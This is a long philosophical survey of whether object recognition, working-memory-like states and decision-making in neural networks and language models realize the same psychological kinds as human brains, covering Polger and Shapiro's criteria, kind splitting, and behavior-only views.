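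The natural comparison for the last criterion is how much people differ from one another. A network that differed from people no more than they differ among themselves would show only individual variation. In the vision case, the closest figures come from monkeys, whose errors agree less with the network's than with one another's. On the 2012 wording, a difference larger than that between individuals counts toward multiple realization. On the 2016 wording, it also matters whether the network differs from monkeys in the same respects in which monkeys differ from each other. Kappa cannot show this because it measures how much errors overlap, not what they have in common.

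Errors are part of performance, so a network that errs unlike any monkey is also less likely to share the monkeys' psychological kind. The same low kappa would therefore help it meet the last criterion and hurt it on the first. To avoid counting one figure twice, researchers need two comparisons. The network's errors should fall within the human range, while its internal workings should fall outside the range found among human brains. Shapiro recommended much the same in 2008, when he suggested looking for different brains with similar visual properties "despite their differences". The monkey figures cannot be used for both comparisons, because decoded "errors" mix performance with internal workings.

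The vision case is therefore not an established case of multiple realization. It may pass the test if psychologists define object recognition loosely and later experiments show that the differences in architecture are relevant. Under a stricter definition, it probably fails at the first step.

### Where each result leads

Polger and Shapiro's criteria determine whether a case counts as multiple realization, but not how to classify a network state that fails them. The following table extends their test to the four ways of classifying network states, an inference that Polger and Shapiro do not draw.

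| Result of the test | Classification it favors |
|---|---|
| No shared psychological kind | Kind splitting or the behavior-only view |
| No lower-level difference, or an irrelevant one | One coarse-grained kind |
| Differences in mechanism that only track differences in performance | Kind splitting, if the performance differences are large |
| All four criteria met | Local reduction, or conceding multiple realization |

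The third row is the least straightforward. A corkscrew with a slightly longer handle than usual fails because the difference is only individual variation, which nobody would treat as making a new kind of corkscrew. If a network's peculiarities were this small, it would be an unusual member of the human kind. But large differences in mechanism can also fail to be distinct from large differences in performance. Psychologists would then have reason to recognize two kinds, since each mechanism would have its own pattern of successes and errors.

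Reviewers do not always agree on which criterion a case fails. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* treats the difference between steel and aluminum as irrelevant, whereas Levin explains it as variation within each type of corkscrew. Both conclude that the corkscrew has only one realization. For a network state, the choice of criterion could determine whether there is one coarse kind or two narrow ones, so a theorist has to explain why the state fails as well as show that it does.

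A state that meets all four criteria does not refute the modest identity theory. A defender of the theory can accept that the state is multiply realized, or identify it with one physical state in humans and another in networks.

### Gillett's and Aizawa's objections

Carl Gillett and Aizawa think Polger and Shapiro make multiple realization too hard to find. Gillett (2003) argued that Shapiro had assumed a "flat" view of realization, on which the realized property and its realizer belong to the same individual. On Gillett's own "dimensioned" view, properties of a thing's parts can realize a property of the whole, as the bonds between carbon atoms realize the hardness of a diamond. Steel and aluminum atoms make corkscrews rigid through different properties, so Gillett counts two realizations where Shapiro counted one. He does not count a further realization when a trace element only tints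 an aluminum corkscrew yellow, because the trace element does not help pull corks.

In *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, Polger and Shapiro reply that Gillett begs the question against the flat view, the same charge he had made against Shapiro. They also argue that he confuses realization with composition. Philosophers introduced the idea of realization to explain how a physical thing can fill a functional role, not how big things get their properties from small ones. Finally, they object that Gillett's definition makes multiple realization impossible. He defines realization as a relation between property instances, such as one person's pain at one moment, and an instance occurs only once, so it cannot be realized in several ways.

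This last objection has little force against the later version of the account. Aizawa (2022) states in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* that a property is multiply realized when different sets of lower-level property instances realize different instances of it, which doesn't require anything to happen twice. The objection about composition is harder to settle, but the four criteria may not depend on the answer. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* combines the criteria with a compositional view and concludes that multiple realization is fairly common in living things.

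If engineers train the same network design twice from different random starting weights, almost every weight may differ at the end, although the two networks label images about equally well. On the Gillett-Aizawa account, these would probably be two realizations of one capacity at the level of units, while Polger and Shapiro could call them individual variants. A test that separates even two copies of one design does little to show whether brains and networks share a kind. Aizawa and Gillett aim instead to describe the relations that scientists rely on when they explain wholes by their parts, and they regard the amount of multiple realization as something to be discovered.

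Aizawa's better challenge comes from what he calls compensatory differences, in which a change in one realizing property makes up for a change in another. For example, hydrogen and oxygen molecules both have a dipole moment of zero, so neither end is more negatively charged than the other. Oxygen atoms attract electrons more strongly than hydrogen atoms do, but the two atoms in each molecule pull equally, so their pulls cancel. The realized property is exactly the same in both molecules, so Shapiro cannot object that a difference in the realizers brings a difference in function.

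In the comments on Polger and Shapiro's *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Aizawa gave the example of the reflex that keeps images steady on the retina when the head moves. Because the head grows between infancy and adulthood, the reflex has to adjust to keep working. Aizawa considered this a fairer test of plasticity than the rewired ferrets, since there has been selection pressure to preserve the reflex through growth but not to repair the effects of such drastic rewiring. Polger and Shapiro answered that nobody has thought compensatory adjustments block reduction, so such adjustments are not multiple realization in the sense that matters. They acknowledged that the disagreement might be verbal.

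Their answer works better for reduction than for identity. If a state stays the same while its detailed physical basis changes, it cannot be identical with any one of those bases. It could still be identical with whatever stays constant, as a zero dipole moment is identical with a balance of forces. An identity theorist who accepts compensation therefore has a reason to describe physical kinds more coarsely.

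The dispute over color vision concerns the criterion of individual variation. Men with normal color vision can have slightly different forms of opsin, a light-sensitive protein, in their red-sensitive cones, and each form absorbs light a little differently. Aizawa and Gillett take this as multiple realization of normal color vision. Polger and Shapiro reply that these are just individual differences among people with normal color vision. Aizawa responds with the example of transducin, a protein that acts after the opsin has absorbed light. He argues that differences in transducin do not affect which colors a person can tell apart, so Polger and Shapiro's reply does not cover them. The example is partly conjectural, because he infers from known mutations that such differences are likely. But the best evidence of multiple realization in networks would have the same form, an internal difference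 with no effect on the performance that defines the shared kind.

### Objections to relying on scientists' classifications

Other critics questioned Polger and Shapiro's reliance on scientific taxonomies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danny Booth (2018) objected that scientists often leave the classification of mental states to philosophers, or define a state by whatever behavior their experiment measures. Couch (2018) found that the book gives two accounts of which differences are relevant. In some places the lower-level sciences determine this, and in others a difference is relevant if it helps to explain the function, whatever scientists think. Polger and Shapiro replied that taxonomies are evidence of real distinctions but can be misleading.

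Booth's objection is stronger for networks than for animals. Engineers commonly measure object recognition by accuracy on a set of labeled images. If that score defined the kind, any sufficiently accurate network would automatically meet the shared-kind criterion. Couch's distinction suggests a remedy for cases where no science has an established classification of both systems. A theorist can ask directly which differences explain the function, and can test the answer by intervening.

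Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) complained that Polger and Shapiro had developed their test using corkscrews and then imposed it on biology. Living systems often maintain a function when their parts change, and she suspected that the criterion of individual variation would exclude many such cases. Polger and Shapiro agreed that functional description is useful in biology but denied that a system is multiply realizable just because scientists can describe it functionally. Their reply also applies to a vision network, since researchers can describe it functionally without showing that it shares that function with a brain.

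### Applying the criteria to language models

*言語モデルのふるまいと多重実現* ("The behavior of language models and multiple realization"; Tsuboi and Sugawara, 2025) applies the book's test to a dispute in linguistics. Some linguists experiment on language models because they cannot control everything a child hears. In one experiment, Cara Su-Yi Leong and Tal Linzen removed most passive uses of certain verbs from a model's training text and examined how its judgments of passive sentences changed. They suggested that the result might extend to how people learn which verbs can be passive.

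Tsuboi and Sugawara divide this reasoning into two steps. The experimenter first shows that some factor causes a behavior in the model, then infers that it causes the same behavior in people. If the behavior is multiply realized in Polger and Shapiro's sense, the second step is not secure, because the model and people produce it in importantly different ways. A linguist who wants to learn about people from models should therefore first show that the two share the behavior, then hope that the case fails the test for multiple realization, either because their differences are irrelevant to the behavior or because they amount only to individual variation.

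Tsuboi and Sugawara apply this to the objection that a trained model's weights are fixed while human mechanisms keep changing. This difference may be no more relevant to judging grammar than a corkscrew's color is to pulling corks. They also warn against setting the standard for shared behavior arbitrarily high, since a model's answers vary with the form and language of the input. They do not decide whether any linguistic capacity is multiply realized.

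Identity theorists can also look at whether findings about language models hold for people. Colin Klein (2008) observed that discoveries about brittle steel seldom hold for brittle glass, and for this reason doubted that brittleness is a genuine scientific kind. If findings about language models regularly held for people, that would be evidence that the matching states belong to a common kind, while regular failures would strengthen the case for classifying them separately. A single success would show little, because two different mechanisms can respond alike to one change in what they learn from.

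The same test applies to the global workspace case. On Dehaene and Naccache's assessment, the lack of dedicated neurons would be like a difference in a corkscrew's metal, and the lack of loops like a difference in its mechanism. If a model can keep information available without such loops, it and the brain might do the same thing in relevantly different ways. But if the loops also produce effects that the model lacks, it is doubtful whether the two meet the shared-kind criterion. The criterion of individual variation cannot yet be applied, because Gurnee and colleagues compared the model with a theory of the human workspace, not with measurements of how much the workspace varies between people.

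## Splitting the psychological kind

An identity theorist who splits a kind puts the human state and the network state into separate, narrower kinds, and either drops the common kind or keeps its name only as a loose label. The split removes Putnam's objection, because a network that recognizes objects without neurons is no counterexample to an identity between *human* object recognition and a brain state. Removing the objection doesn't show that the split is correct. Its defenders argue that findings about one state may not hold for the other, and that states with different physical realizers have different causal powers.

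### Jade and projection

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) began with the example of jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, then learn from their records that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about the color of nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore not projectible, meaning that the examined pieces do not give the usual support for expecting the next piece of jade to be green.

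The same problem arises whenever someone combines two unlike classes into one. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996), a reply to Kim, illustrates it with a drug. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also belongs to the class of people who have arthritis or lupus. If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone in that class, they would confirm that it helps people with lupus, although nobody has tried it on them.

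One could object that any class can be described as a mixture. Emeralds, for instance, are either African or non-African, yet "emeralds are green" is a respectable law. Kim answered that describing emeralds this way is harmless because African and other emeralds are similar in the ways that matter to a mineralogist, while jadeite and nephrite are not.

He then applied the point to pain. Psychologists might establish that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. If this is true because of how human brains are wired, it gives no reason to expect the same of Martians with quite different wiring. It would be equally uncertain whether a finding about how people recognize objects applied to an artificial network.

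Colin Klein's comparison of brittle steel with brittle glass supports the same conclusion, but he does not want scientists to give up words like "brittle". In *An ideal solution to disputes about multiply realized kinds*, he argues that many such words refer to idealized models, which would make them more like "frictionless plane" than like "jadeite". On this view, "global workspace" could name a simplified model that a brain and a language model each fit to some extent. Researchers could keep the term after splitting the kind, but they could not assume that a discovery about one system would hold for the other.

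### The argument from causal powers

Kim's more direct argument runs as follows:

1. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, that is, by what they can bring about.
2. When a physical state realizes a mental state on some occasion, the mental state has exactly the causal powers that the physical state has on that occasion.
3. The physical states that realize a mental kind in different sorts of systems have different causal powers.
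4. So mental states with different sorts of realizers belong to different scientific kinds.

He defended step 2 by arguing that if a mental state could do more than its realizer, it would have new causal powers with no physical explanation, which he thought no serious physicalist could accept. He concluded that a mental kind breaks up into a separate kind for each sort of physical state that realizes it.

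Kim took step 3, the claim that mental states have very different realizers, from his opponents and argued only for what would follow if it were true. To apply his argument to a network, a theorist first has to show that the network and the brain are relevantly different realizers of one mental state. Good performance alone doesn't show this, and nobody has shown it in the vision case. If the network doesn't share the capacity, a theorist can separate the two states without Kim's argument.

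Step 4 is doubtful because Kim himself required only *similar* causal powers within a kind. A brain state can release neurotransmitters and a network state can warm a processor, but neither power affects which label the system gives a photograph. If every power counted, the same trained network would have different kinds of state on different makes of chip. Two states can differ in most respects and still belong to the same kind if only the relevant powers count.

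Weiskopf's *The functional unity of special science kinds* gives a biological example. Mach bands are illusory light or dark stripes that appear at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. Both horseshoe crabs and mammals perceive them. The standard explanation is lateral inhibition, in which strongly stimulated cells dampen their neighbors' signals. This sharpens edges and produces the bands as a side effect. The crab's inhibitory fibers form an almost random tangle and use histamine as a transmitter, while a mammal's retina has orderly layers and uses GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas with lateral inhibition, whose electrical responses resemble those of living retinas.

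Weiskopf acknowledges that lateral inhibition may not fully explain Mach bands. Even if it doesn't, very different mechanisms would still share the inhibition and its effect on edges. A difference in realizers is therefore a reason to check whether findings carry over, but it doesn't prove that they won't. Kim linked his two arguments in a way that allows this check, since he held that causal powers involve laws and that laws are projectible.

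### The precedent of memory

Psychologists have split a mental kind before, in the case of memory. In the 1950s, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a man known as H. M. to relieve his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not retain new facts or events, but he could still learn new skills. From his case and from animal studies, researchers concluded that declarative memory (for facts and events) and procedural memory (for skills) depend on different mechanisms, so they stopped treating memory as one kind.

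In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) identified the principle behind this inference, which is that if a supposed instance of one kind has two distinct realizers, there are really two kinds. He thought neuroscientists often relied on this principle without saying so, and that it was too strong as it stood. Each kidney can fail while the other works, but nobody infers that there are two kinds of blood filtering. Biologists also didn't divide mice into several kinds of thing when they found many independent mechanisms inside each mouse.

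Craver therefore restricted the principle in two ways. It applies to activities and properties, such as remembering, but not to whole entities, such as mice. And it supports a split only if the states also differ in context and history. Declarative and procedural memory meet this second condition. Events trigger declarative memories, which people use in conversation, whereas people acquire procedural memories by doing things. Procedural memory also evolved earlier and is found even in sea slugs.

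H. M. is an imperfect precedent for splitting human from network states. His case involved two mechanisms in one person, which Craver distinguished from multiple realization. A surgeon can damage one kind of memory and spare the other, but no comparable operation can be done on a person and a network together. The precedent shows that psychologists will revise a familiar category when they find separate mechanisms, but not that they must do so whenever two systems differ internally.

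The nearest parallel to H. M. is within a single language model. In the experiment with the Spanish passage, the swap to "French" affected Claude's naming of the language but not its writing, which suggests that Claude does the two by partly separate means. Someone could use this result to split a category of network states. But people can also do things fluently without being able to report how, so such a split might make the model look more like a person.

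### Color vision, a kind that scientists kept

In *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, Aizawa and Gillett (2011) use color vision to show that scientists do not always "eliminate and split", although defenders of splitting sometimes treat memory as typical of scientific practice. The red-sensitive pigment has two common forms. About 44 percent of people have the form that absorbs light most strongly at 552.4 nanometers, and about 56 percent have the form that absorbs most strongly at 556.7 nanometers. The green-sensitive pigment also has two common forms, one found in 94 percent of people and the other in 6 percent. Splitting normal color vision by combinations of these forms would give four kinds, but vision scientists still recognize one.

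Experimenters select people with normal color vision by asking them to read numerals in patterns of colored dots. They then use a finer test, in which people mix two lights until they match a third, to measure small differences among those who passed. In 1994, the vision scientists He and Shevell described these as individual differences. They suggested that their measurements might be useful for sorting people into subtypes by pigment, but they did not suggest sorting people by the lens or the central retina, which also affect color matching.

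Aizawa and Gillett conclude that scientists may respond to a newly discovered difference between realizers in any of three ways. They may split the kind, as they did with memory. They may keep the kind and record individual differences within it, as they did with the pigments. Or they may leave the psychological theory alone because the difference doesn't affect what the theory explains, as they do with the reaction rates of certain proteins in the eye. Their choice depends on the psychological theory as well as the neuroscience.

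The two human pigments differ by only about four nanometers, far less than a brain differs from a language model, so vision scientists can group the pigments under one kind without having to do the same for brains and language models. But the example does show that scientists don't automatically split a kind when its realizers differ.

### Counting what carries over

If projection is what makes a kind useful, a theorist can decide whether to split by counting how many findings about people hold for the network:

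1. List the generalizations that psychologists have established for the human state, before looking at the network's results.
2. Remove any that merely restate the definition of the capacity or describe its neural basis.
3. Test the rest on the network, using interventions where a generalization is about causes.
4. Compare the share that carries over with the share that carries over from one person to another, and split the kind if the network's share is far lower.

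The removals in step 2 keep the result from being fixed in advance for either side. A definition of object recognition is true of every system that has the capacity, so its carrying over would tell us nothing new. A list full of facts about neurotransmitters would guarantee failure, because no artificial network has neurotransmitters.

The workspace in Anthropic's Claude models is a recent test case. The left-hand column below lists global workspace theory's claims about people. The middle column lists the results that Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2026 and the structural differences that Dehaene and Naccache noted.

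| Claim about the human workspace | Finding in the language model | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| People can report its contents | The model can report the contents of the J-space | Yes |
| People can bring something into it on request | The model can do so on instruction | Yes |
| People use it in silent reasoning | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6 | Yes |
| Routine processing continues without it | The model writes fluent Spanish after the swap to "French" | Yes |
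| It holds only a few items at a time | About six words from an unrelated list are present at once | Yes |
| Many processes can use the same content | An exchanged concept gave the fitting answer in 76 of 192 trials | Partly |
| Contents enter it by ignition | The middle layers settle on one of two blended countries | Partly |
| Loops between regions sustain its contents | Activity passes forward through the layers, with a loop only through the model's own output | No |
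| Dedicated neurons with long fibers support it | The directions run across ordinary units | No |

Of the nine claims, five carry over, two partly carry over and two do not. The two that do not describe how the brain is built, so step 2 removes them. If "workspace" only means information available for report and reasoning, the claims about report and silent reasoning restate the definition, so they drop out too. Of the remaining five, three carry over fully and two partly, which is too much agreement to justify a split. Someone who agrees with Dehaene and Naccache that the loops are a key difference might restore that row, and then three of six claims would carry over fully.

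However, the count is weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the theory's signatures, so the list was not independent of the search for a likeness. The theory is also contested, and some of its claims are less secure than ordinary psychological findings. A better list would include results such as the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that appears within about half a second of the first. It is unclear how to test this on a language model, because its input is a sequence of tokens with no fixed rate. Step 4 also requires a figure for agreement between people, like the one the vision studies needed for pairs of monkeys, but the workspace studies don't include one.

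### Lost generalizations

The oldest objection to splitting is that if psychologists narrowed their kinds enough to match specific neural kinds, they would miss most generalizations that hold across realizers. Ned Block made this argument in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn shows what they could miss. An American pedestrian sees a car accident, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the emergency number can predict that the next digit will be 1. A physiologist who described only neurons and muscles would need a separate account for every way of seeing the accident, learning the number and moving a finger.

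Kim accepted that human pain, reptilian pain and so on would each need a separate theory, with no single theory of pain for every creature. He compared this with jade, for which a theory of jadeite and a theory of nephrite are enough. Similarly, a theorist who splits a psychological kind in two could keep a finding that holds for both new kinds by stating it once for each. She would lose no predictions about systems she had already studied, but would have no explanation of why the same law held for both kinds and no reason to expect it in a third.

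How much this matters depends on how many laws recur. Block distinguished properties that result from the problem a system has to solve from those that are peculiar to its material. After an amputation, some people feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the areas for hand and cheek are neighbors in the sensory cortex. Nobody should expect this of a creature with a different brain. But Roger Shepard found a pattern that Block did expect elsewhere. When an animal or person has learned something about one stimulus, the probability of treating another in the same way falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them:

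probability = e^(−kd)

Here d is the distance and k sets how quickly the probability falls. If the probability is 0.5 at one unit of distance, it is 0.25 at two units and 0.125 at three. Shepard's data included color perception in pigeons and Morse code perception in people. He also showed that, under simple assumptions, a good engineer would build in the same curve. Block predicted that even an all-purpose artificial intelligence would show this curve. Researchers can test his prediction on networks, and confirmation would count against a split.

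Block concluded that being a kind is relative and a matter of degree. People and networks might form one kind for predicting how they generalize, and two kinds for predicting what happens when they lose a part. An identity theorist can accept that projection comes in degrees, but identity does not, so she still has to say which of these groupings she identifies with a physical state.

### Where splitting stops

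If a different physical basis always made a different kind, it would be hard to stop at two kinds. No two human brains are alike, and one person's brain changes with age and injury. Block joked that the theorist might end up with "Ned-pain-now". The color pigments already give four combinations, and if three more proteins in the eye each had two forms, there would be 32. Aizawa and Gillett point out that a theory with such narrow kinds would contain few if any generalizations across people. Separate training runs of one network design raise the same problem.

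Kim replied that neuroscientists would not look for the common neural basis of a mental state if they expected people to differ greatly, and that their research seems worthwhile. If people did differ that much, there might be no science of human psychology, but each person's mind would still depend on that person's own neurobiology. This may be true, but it doesn't show where one kind ends and the next begins.

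There is reason to stop splitting a psychological kind when findings about one member also hold for the others. Two training runs belong to the same kind if discoveries about one are reliable guides to the other, even if their weights differ. Different models might not belong together, however. Neel Nanda's team reproduced only some of the Claude results in Qwen, and if this reflects a real difference rather than a mistake in the replication, the two models might need separate kinds.

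A theorist who adopts this stopping rule can no longer guarantee that the line will fall between brains and machines. Findings about people might apply to some networks better than findings about one network apply to another.

### Splitting to save the theory

If engineers built a network whose errors, response times and stages of processing matched a person's as closely as people match one another, an identity theorist could still say that it had only network recognition. If she is free to do this with every match, no result can count against her claim that human recognition is a brain state, but only because she redescribes each possible counterexample.

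The identity theorist's best reply is that a serious split leads to testable predictions. The researchers who divided memory could expect further injuries to affect one sort and spare the other. Someone who separates human from network recognition should likewise expect new findings about people to fail for networks more often than not, and should say which ones. If the findings keep holding for networks, she was wrong to separate the two. The modest identity theory also gives her less need to split kinds to protect her view, since it allows some mental kinds to have several realizers.

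An ad hoc split, by contrast, leads to no new expectations. The theorist announces it after learning of the match, and the only difference she can cite is the material. She may also apply a double standard, such as separating a network from people over a difference in errors no larger than the one she tolerates between two people. Craver's condition helps only partly. The part about history is too easy to meet, because evolution and upbringing always shape brains, while a training program sets a network's weights. The theorist should therefore also show that different circumstances trigger the two states or that the systems use them differently.

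### Mental words after a split

Suppose someone says that Claude is holding a spider in mind while it works out the number of legs. If "holding in mind" names the human kind, and a theorist has good grounds for the split, the sentence is false even though the model gets the answer right. If the phrase names the network kind, the sentence may be true, but the phrase has changed its meaning, as "memory" did when engineers began using it for computer storage.

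A speaker can also use the phrase loosely for both, as jewelers use "jade". Kim allowed for this by distinguishing a concept from a kind, since people can share criteria for applying a word even if the things it applies to have no scientific unity. In this loose sense, the phrase is true of Claude if the model meets the criteria. But nobody could infer from the phrase alone that psychologists' findings about people holding things in mind also apply to the model.

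## Limiting the shared kind to behavior

A theorist who splits a kind still credits the network with a psychological state, though a different one from ours, while a theorist who limits the shared kind to behavior credits it with none. On this second view, a person and a network both name the object in a photograph, but they do it in different ways. The person names a dog because she has recognized it, while the network produces the word "dog" by a process that belongs to no psychological kind. These theorists can say that the network names a dog, but not that it sees or recognizes one. Putnam's first premise requires a mental kind with several realizers, so two ways of naming objects support it only if naming objects is itself a mental state.

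Baysan, in *Review of Polger & Shapiro’s The Multiple Realization Book*, asks a similar question about fish. If swimming is exactly what people do when they swim, do fish swim? An observer on the bank can confirm that both move through the water. Whether they do the same kind of thing depends on what else swimming involves, and the observer would have to look at how each moves.

### Artificial intelligence in the 2016 book

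*The Multiple Realization Book* contains much of the reasoning behind this view, but its conclusion about artificial intelligence is more cautious. Polger and Shapiro discuss the subject as indirect evidence, meaning evidence that might make multiple realizability probable even without an actual case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, they recast the appeal to the "conceptual possibility" of artificial minds as a comparison. The question is whether the evidence (E) makes multiple realizability (MR) more likely than mind-brain identity (ID), and they argue that it doesn't. Bayes' theorem shows what such an argument needs:

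P(MR | E) / P(ID | E) = [P(E | MR) / P(E | ID)] × [P(MR) / P(ID)]

Evidence raises the odds of multiple realizability only if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on identity. People can imagine a thinking machine whichever hypothesis is true, so their ability to imagine one doesn't change the odds. In a line that Baysan quotes, Polger and Shapiro write that the "possibility of evidence is not evidence of a possibility". A machine with our psychology might count against their view if someone actually built one.

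Baysan objects that they never explain what, apart from actual cases, could support a claim about possibility. He also suspects them of treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, though they reject that inference. The objection matters less for networks, because some networks do name objects. Their success is then the evidence, and the identity theorist has to argue that it is about as probable without a shared psychological state as with one.

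Polger and Shapiro refuse to treat matching behavior as proof of a shared psychological function, which helps the identity theorist here. Godman explains that they avoid behaviorism by tying a psychological kind to the cognitive process that accomplishes a task, not to the accomplishment. But they do not claim that machines lack our psychological states. On OUPblog, they say the cases from artificial intelligence and elsewhere "often fall well short" of definitive multiple realization, and they leave room for better evidence. The behavior-only view goes further, so it needs evidence that the processes differ.

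### Look-up tables and chess programs

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation without working anything out. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. The judge could not tell it from a person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

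Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could type any of 1,000 sentences at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, because he was arguing against defining intelligence in terms of behavior. Cao uses the impossibility to argue that people misdescribe the machine when they say it has a mind's functional organization, since the laws of nature would prevent it from having one.

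Polger and Shapiro refused to count stories about Commander Data as evidence, so an identity theorist who follows them can't count Block's story as evidence about real machines. She can use it to show that inferring process from behavior is invalid, but not that doing so usually leads to a false conclusion. A language model with 70 billion weights also has far too few weights to be a look-up table that stores a reply to every conversation, so it must compute most of its replies somehow.

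Chess is a real case of different processes producing similar behavior. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster considers only a tiny fraction as many and relies on experience to choose them. Both produce excellent moves, but a psychologist's findings about how grandmasters narrow their search would not hold for Deep Blue.

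A chess move can take many physical forms, but, as Cao warned, this is a fact about the player's outputs and not evidence about how the player chose them. It therefore doesn't show that choosing a move is equally independent of its material. That inference draws on medium independence, the claim that a computation depends only on differences along certain dimensions of its vehicles, not on their material. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, whom Polger and Shapiro quote, adds that a medium-independent process can have inputs and outputs of many physical forms. Chess moves meet this condition, while a mousetrap fails it because it has to deal with mice.

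Cao's distinction between outputs and processes gives the behavior-only view limited support. Her doubts about multiple realization mainly concern the whole range of states in a living brain. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about multiple realization of very specific capacities under restrictive conditions, and cites several network models as relatively successful alternative realizations of narrow cognitive capacities. Object recognition in still photographs may be one such capacity.

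### What a computational model describes

Researchers often say that a brain and a network compute the same thing. Mazviita Chirimuuta's account of computational models in neuroscience suggests that this may mean little more than that the two behave alike. As Polger and Shapiro report it, some of these models ignore the biophysics of neurons and explain their responses by what the responses are good for. For example, neighboring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so a cell that signals only differences avoids sending the same information twice. This explains why the cell's response is useful without describing the mechanism that produces it.

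On this account, the model redescribes the system's behavior in terms of the goals it achieves. A network that fits the same model would achieve the same goal, perhaps by other means. Polger and Shapiro argued similarly in 2016 that many computational explanations are better understood as precise descriptions of a task. They have since pointed out that digestion also has an input (undigested food) and an output (digested food), which is a poor reason to regard a stomach as a computer.

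Chirimuuta also proposes that comparisons between brains and computers are analogies, and that researchers' interests help determine which similarities are relevant. An identity theorist should be wary of adopting this proposal. If the similarities between a brain process and a network process depend on someone's interests, their differences arguably do too, which makes it hard to state as a plain fact that the two share no psychological state.

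The account fits the results of interventions less well than it fits models of what a system achieves. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", they learned about a step the model took to reach its answer. A theorist can deny that people take the same step, but she can't dismiss the finding as a redescription of the output.

### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained to match human behavior. They presented it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, including gambling, memory and category-learning tasks. The data set, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They then took Meta's Llama 3.1, kept its 70 billion weights fixed, and trained a small set of additional weights to predict each choice from the instructions and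 the preceding trials. They held back some participants' data for testing.

They scored the predictions by the average negative log-likelihood, where p is the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually chose:

score = −(1/N) × sum of ln p over N choices

Lower scores are better. A model that gave the chosen option a probability of 0.8 would score 0.22 on that trial, and one that gave it 0.2 would score 1.61. The table shows the average scores for held-out participants converted back into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean).

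| Model | Score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Existing cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur's advantage is moderate, but it held in almost every experiment. The model also predicted choices in tasks that differed from its training data, for instance when a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships, or when there were three options instead of two.

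Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's activations with brain scans of 94 people making a series of two-stage decisions. They fitted weighted sums of the activations to the scans, much as vision researchers do with recordings from neurons. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although the extra training had used only choices. The match therefore extends beyond outputs to internal activity. However, they did not alter the activations to see whether Centaur's decisions would change as a person's would.

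Critics doubt that Centaur shares human processes. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, gave it tasks in which human limits are well known. It recalled as many as 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions, in one condition telling the model always to output the same letter. Centaur still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, often better than the cognitive models did. It may have relied on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat a successful one, without using the task description.

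Binz and colleagues had presented Centaur only as a first step toward a theory of cognition. They showed one use for it by finding choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler model missed, then revising the simpler model to account for them. A defender could add that recalling 256 digits is far from anything in the training data. These are good defenses of Centaur as a research instrument, but an instrument can be useful without working as people do.

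For memory, the criticisms favor the behavior-only view. The limit of about seven digits is among the best-known features of human short-term memory, and a system without it probably retains digits by other means. The same result also narrows the behavior that Centaur and people share, because they perform differently on long lists. The case is less clear for two-stage decisions. The brain scans are some evidence of a common process, but no one has yet run the experiment that could confirm it, which would change the activations that predict the scans.

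### When the view is available

The behavior-only view fits a capacity when outputs agree and there is positive evidence that the internal processes differ, as with chess. Not knowing what the processes are is not enough. The view fails when an internal state of the network predicts the relevant neural activity and changing that state alters behavior as expected from the comparison with the brain. Neither of the two main cases so far meets both conditions, because Yamins and colleagues did not intervene on their networks, and Gurnee and colleagues did not compare Claude's activity with brain recordings.

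*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by finding where brain activity is stronger for sentences than for strings of meaningless words. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same contrast to select units in 18 language models. Switching off these units caused severe deficits on language tests, while switching off random units did not. Damage to the language areas of a human brain likewise impairs language. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language system better than random units did.

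This result makes it hard to maintain that language models and speakers share only fluent output. It doesn't show that they process sentences in the same way, because units that are necessary for a task in both systems can carry out different steps in each. Identifying those steps would require finer interventions. McGrath and Russin argue that if a model turned out to generate human-like sentences by implementing the compositional structure that linguists describe, its success would confirm decades of syntactic theory. The model and its users would also share a structure that linguists already use to explain human speech.

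### The charge of inconsistency

Identity theorists reject, for people, the behaviorist view that to have a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. An identity theorist who thinks that behavior never suffices for a mental state should say the same about a network. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes the best sense of its behavior, would disagree with her in both cases. She is inconsistent if she considers only the network's behavior and disregards internal evidence that she would accept about a person.

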